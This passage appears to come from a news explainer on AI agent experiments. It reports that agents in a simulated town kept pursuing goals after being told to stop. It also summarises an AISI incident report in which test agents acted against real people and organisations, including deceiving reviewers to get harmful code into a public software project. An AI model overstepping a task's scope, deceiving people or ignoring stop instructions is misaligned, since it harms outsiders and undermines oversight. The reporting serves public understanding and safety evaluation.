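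Two outside researchers gave Live Science similar assessments. Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University sees the town as a way to stress-test what might happen, not as a forecast, and notes that open-ended worlds make it harder to isolate causes. Adrian Kosowski of the company Pathway warned against reading too much into single runs. Kosowski thinks such tests become science only when researchers can reproduce and explain the sudden changes they observe.

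The second study had seven worlds, ran for 16 days and added staged shocks such as phishing attacks and false reports that people were about to close the town. According to Journal du Net, the agents' roles stayed the same and the tools still included hitting and arson, so neither study tested a town without them. *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian news report, says that the all-Grok world again ended on the fourth day, when agents that had failed to cooperate ran out of energy. This makes it less likely that the first collapse was a fluke, although the same company ran both studies with much the same design.

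According to the Bulgarian report, some agents also kept pursuing a goal after being told to stop. If the logs confirm this, it would be a clearer case of disobedience than the fires, because an instruction to stop is much harder to interpret as an invitation. It matters who gave the instruction and how they worded it.

### From the town to the open internet

Agents can also go beyond their task when the people affected are real, as happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a computer-security exercise that it ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into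 a public software project and deceived people to win approval, but a human reviewer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The agents were trying to solve the task, and had no avatars and, unlike those in the town, no needs or roles that rewarded confrontation. But here too the operator had left the harmful actions possible, by allowing internet access and switching off the developers' safety filters, and had not explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though agents overstepped in runs with correct instructions as well. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed that they were in a fictional test. It noticed the incident only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. It is now adding finer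 controls on network access and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test.
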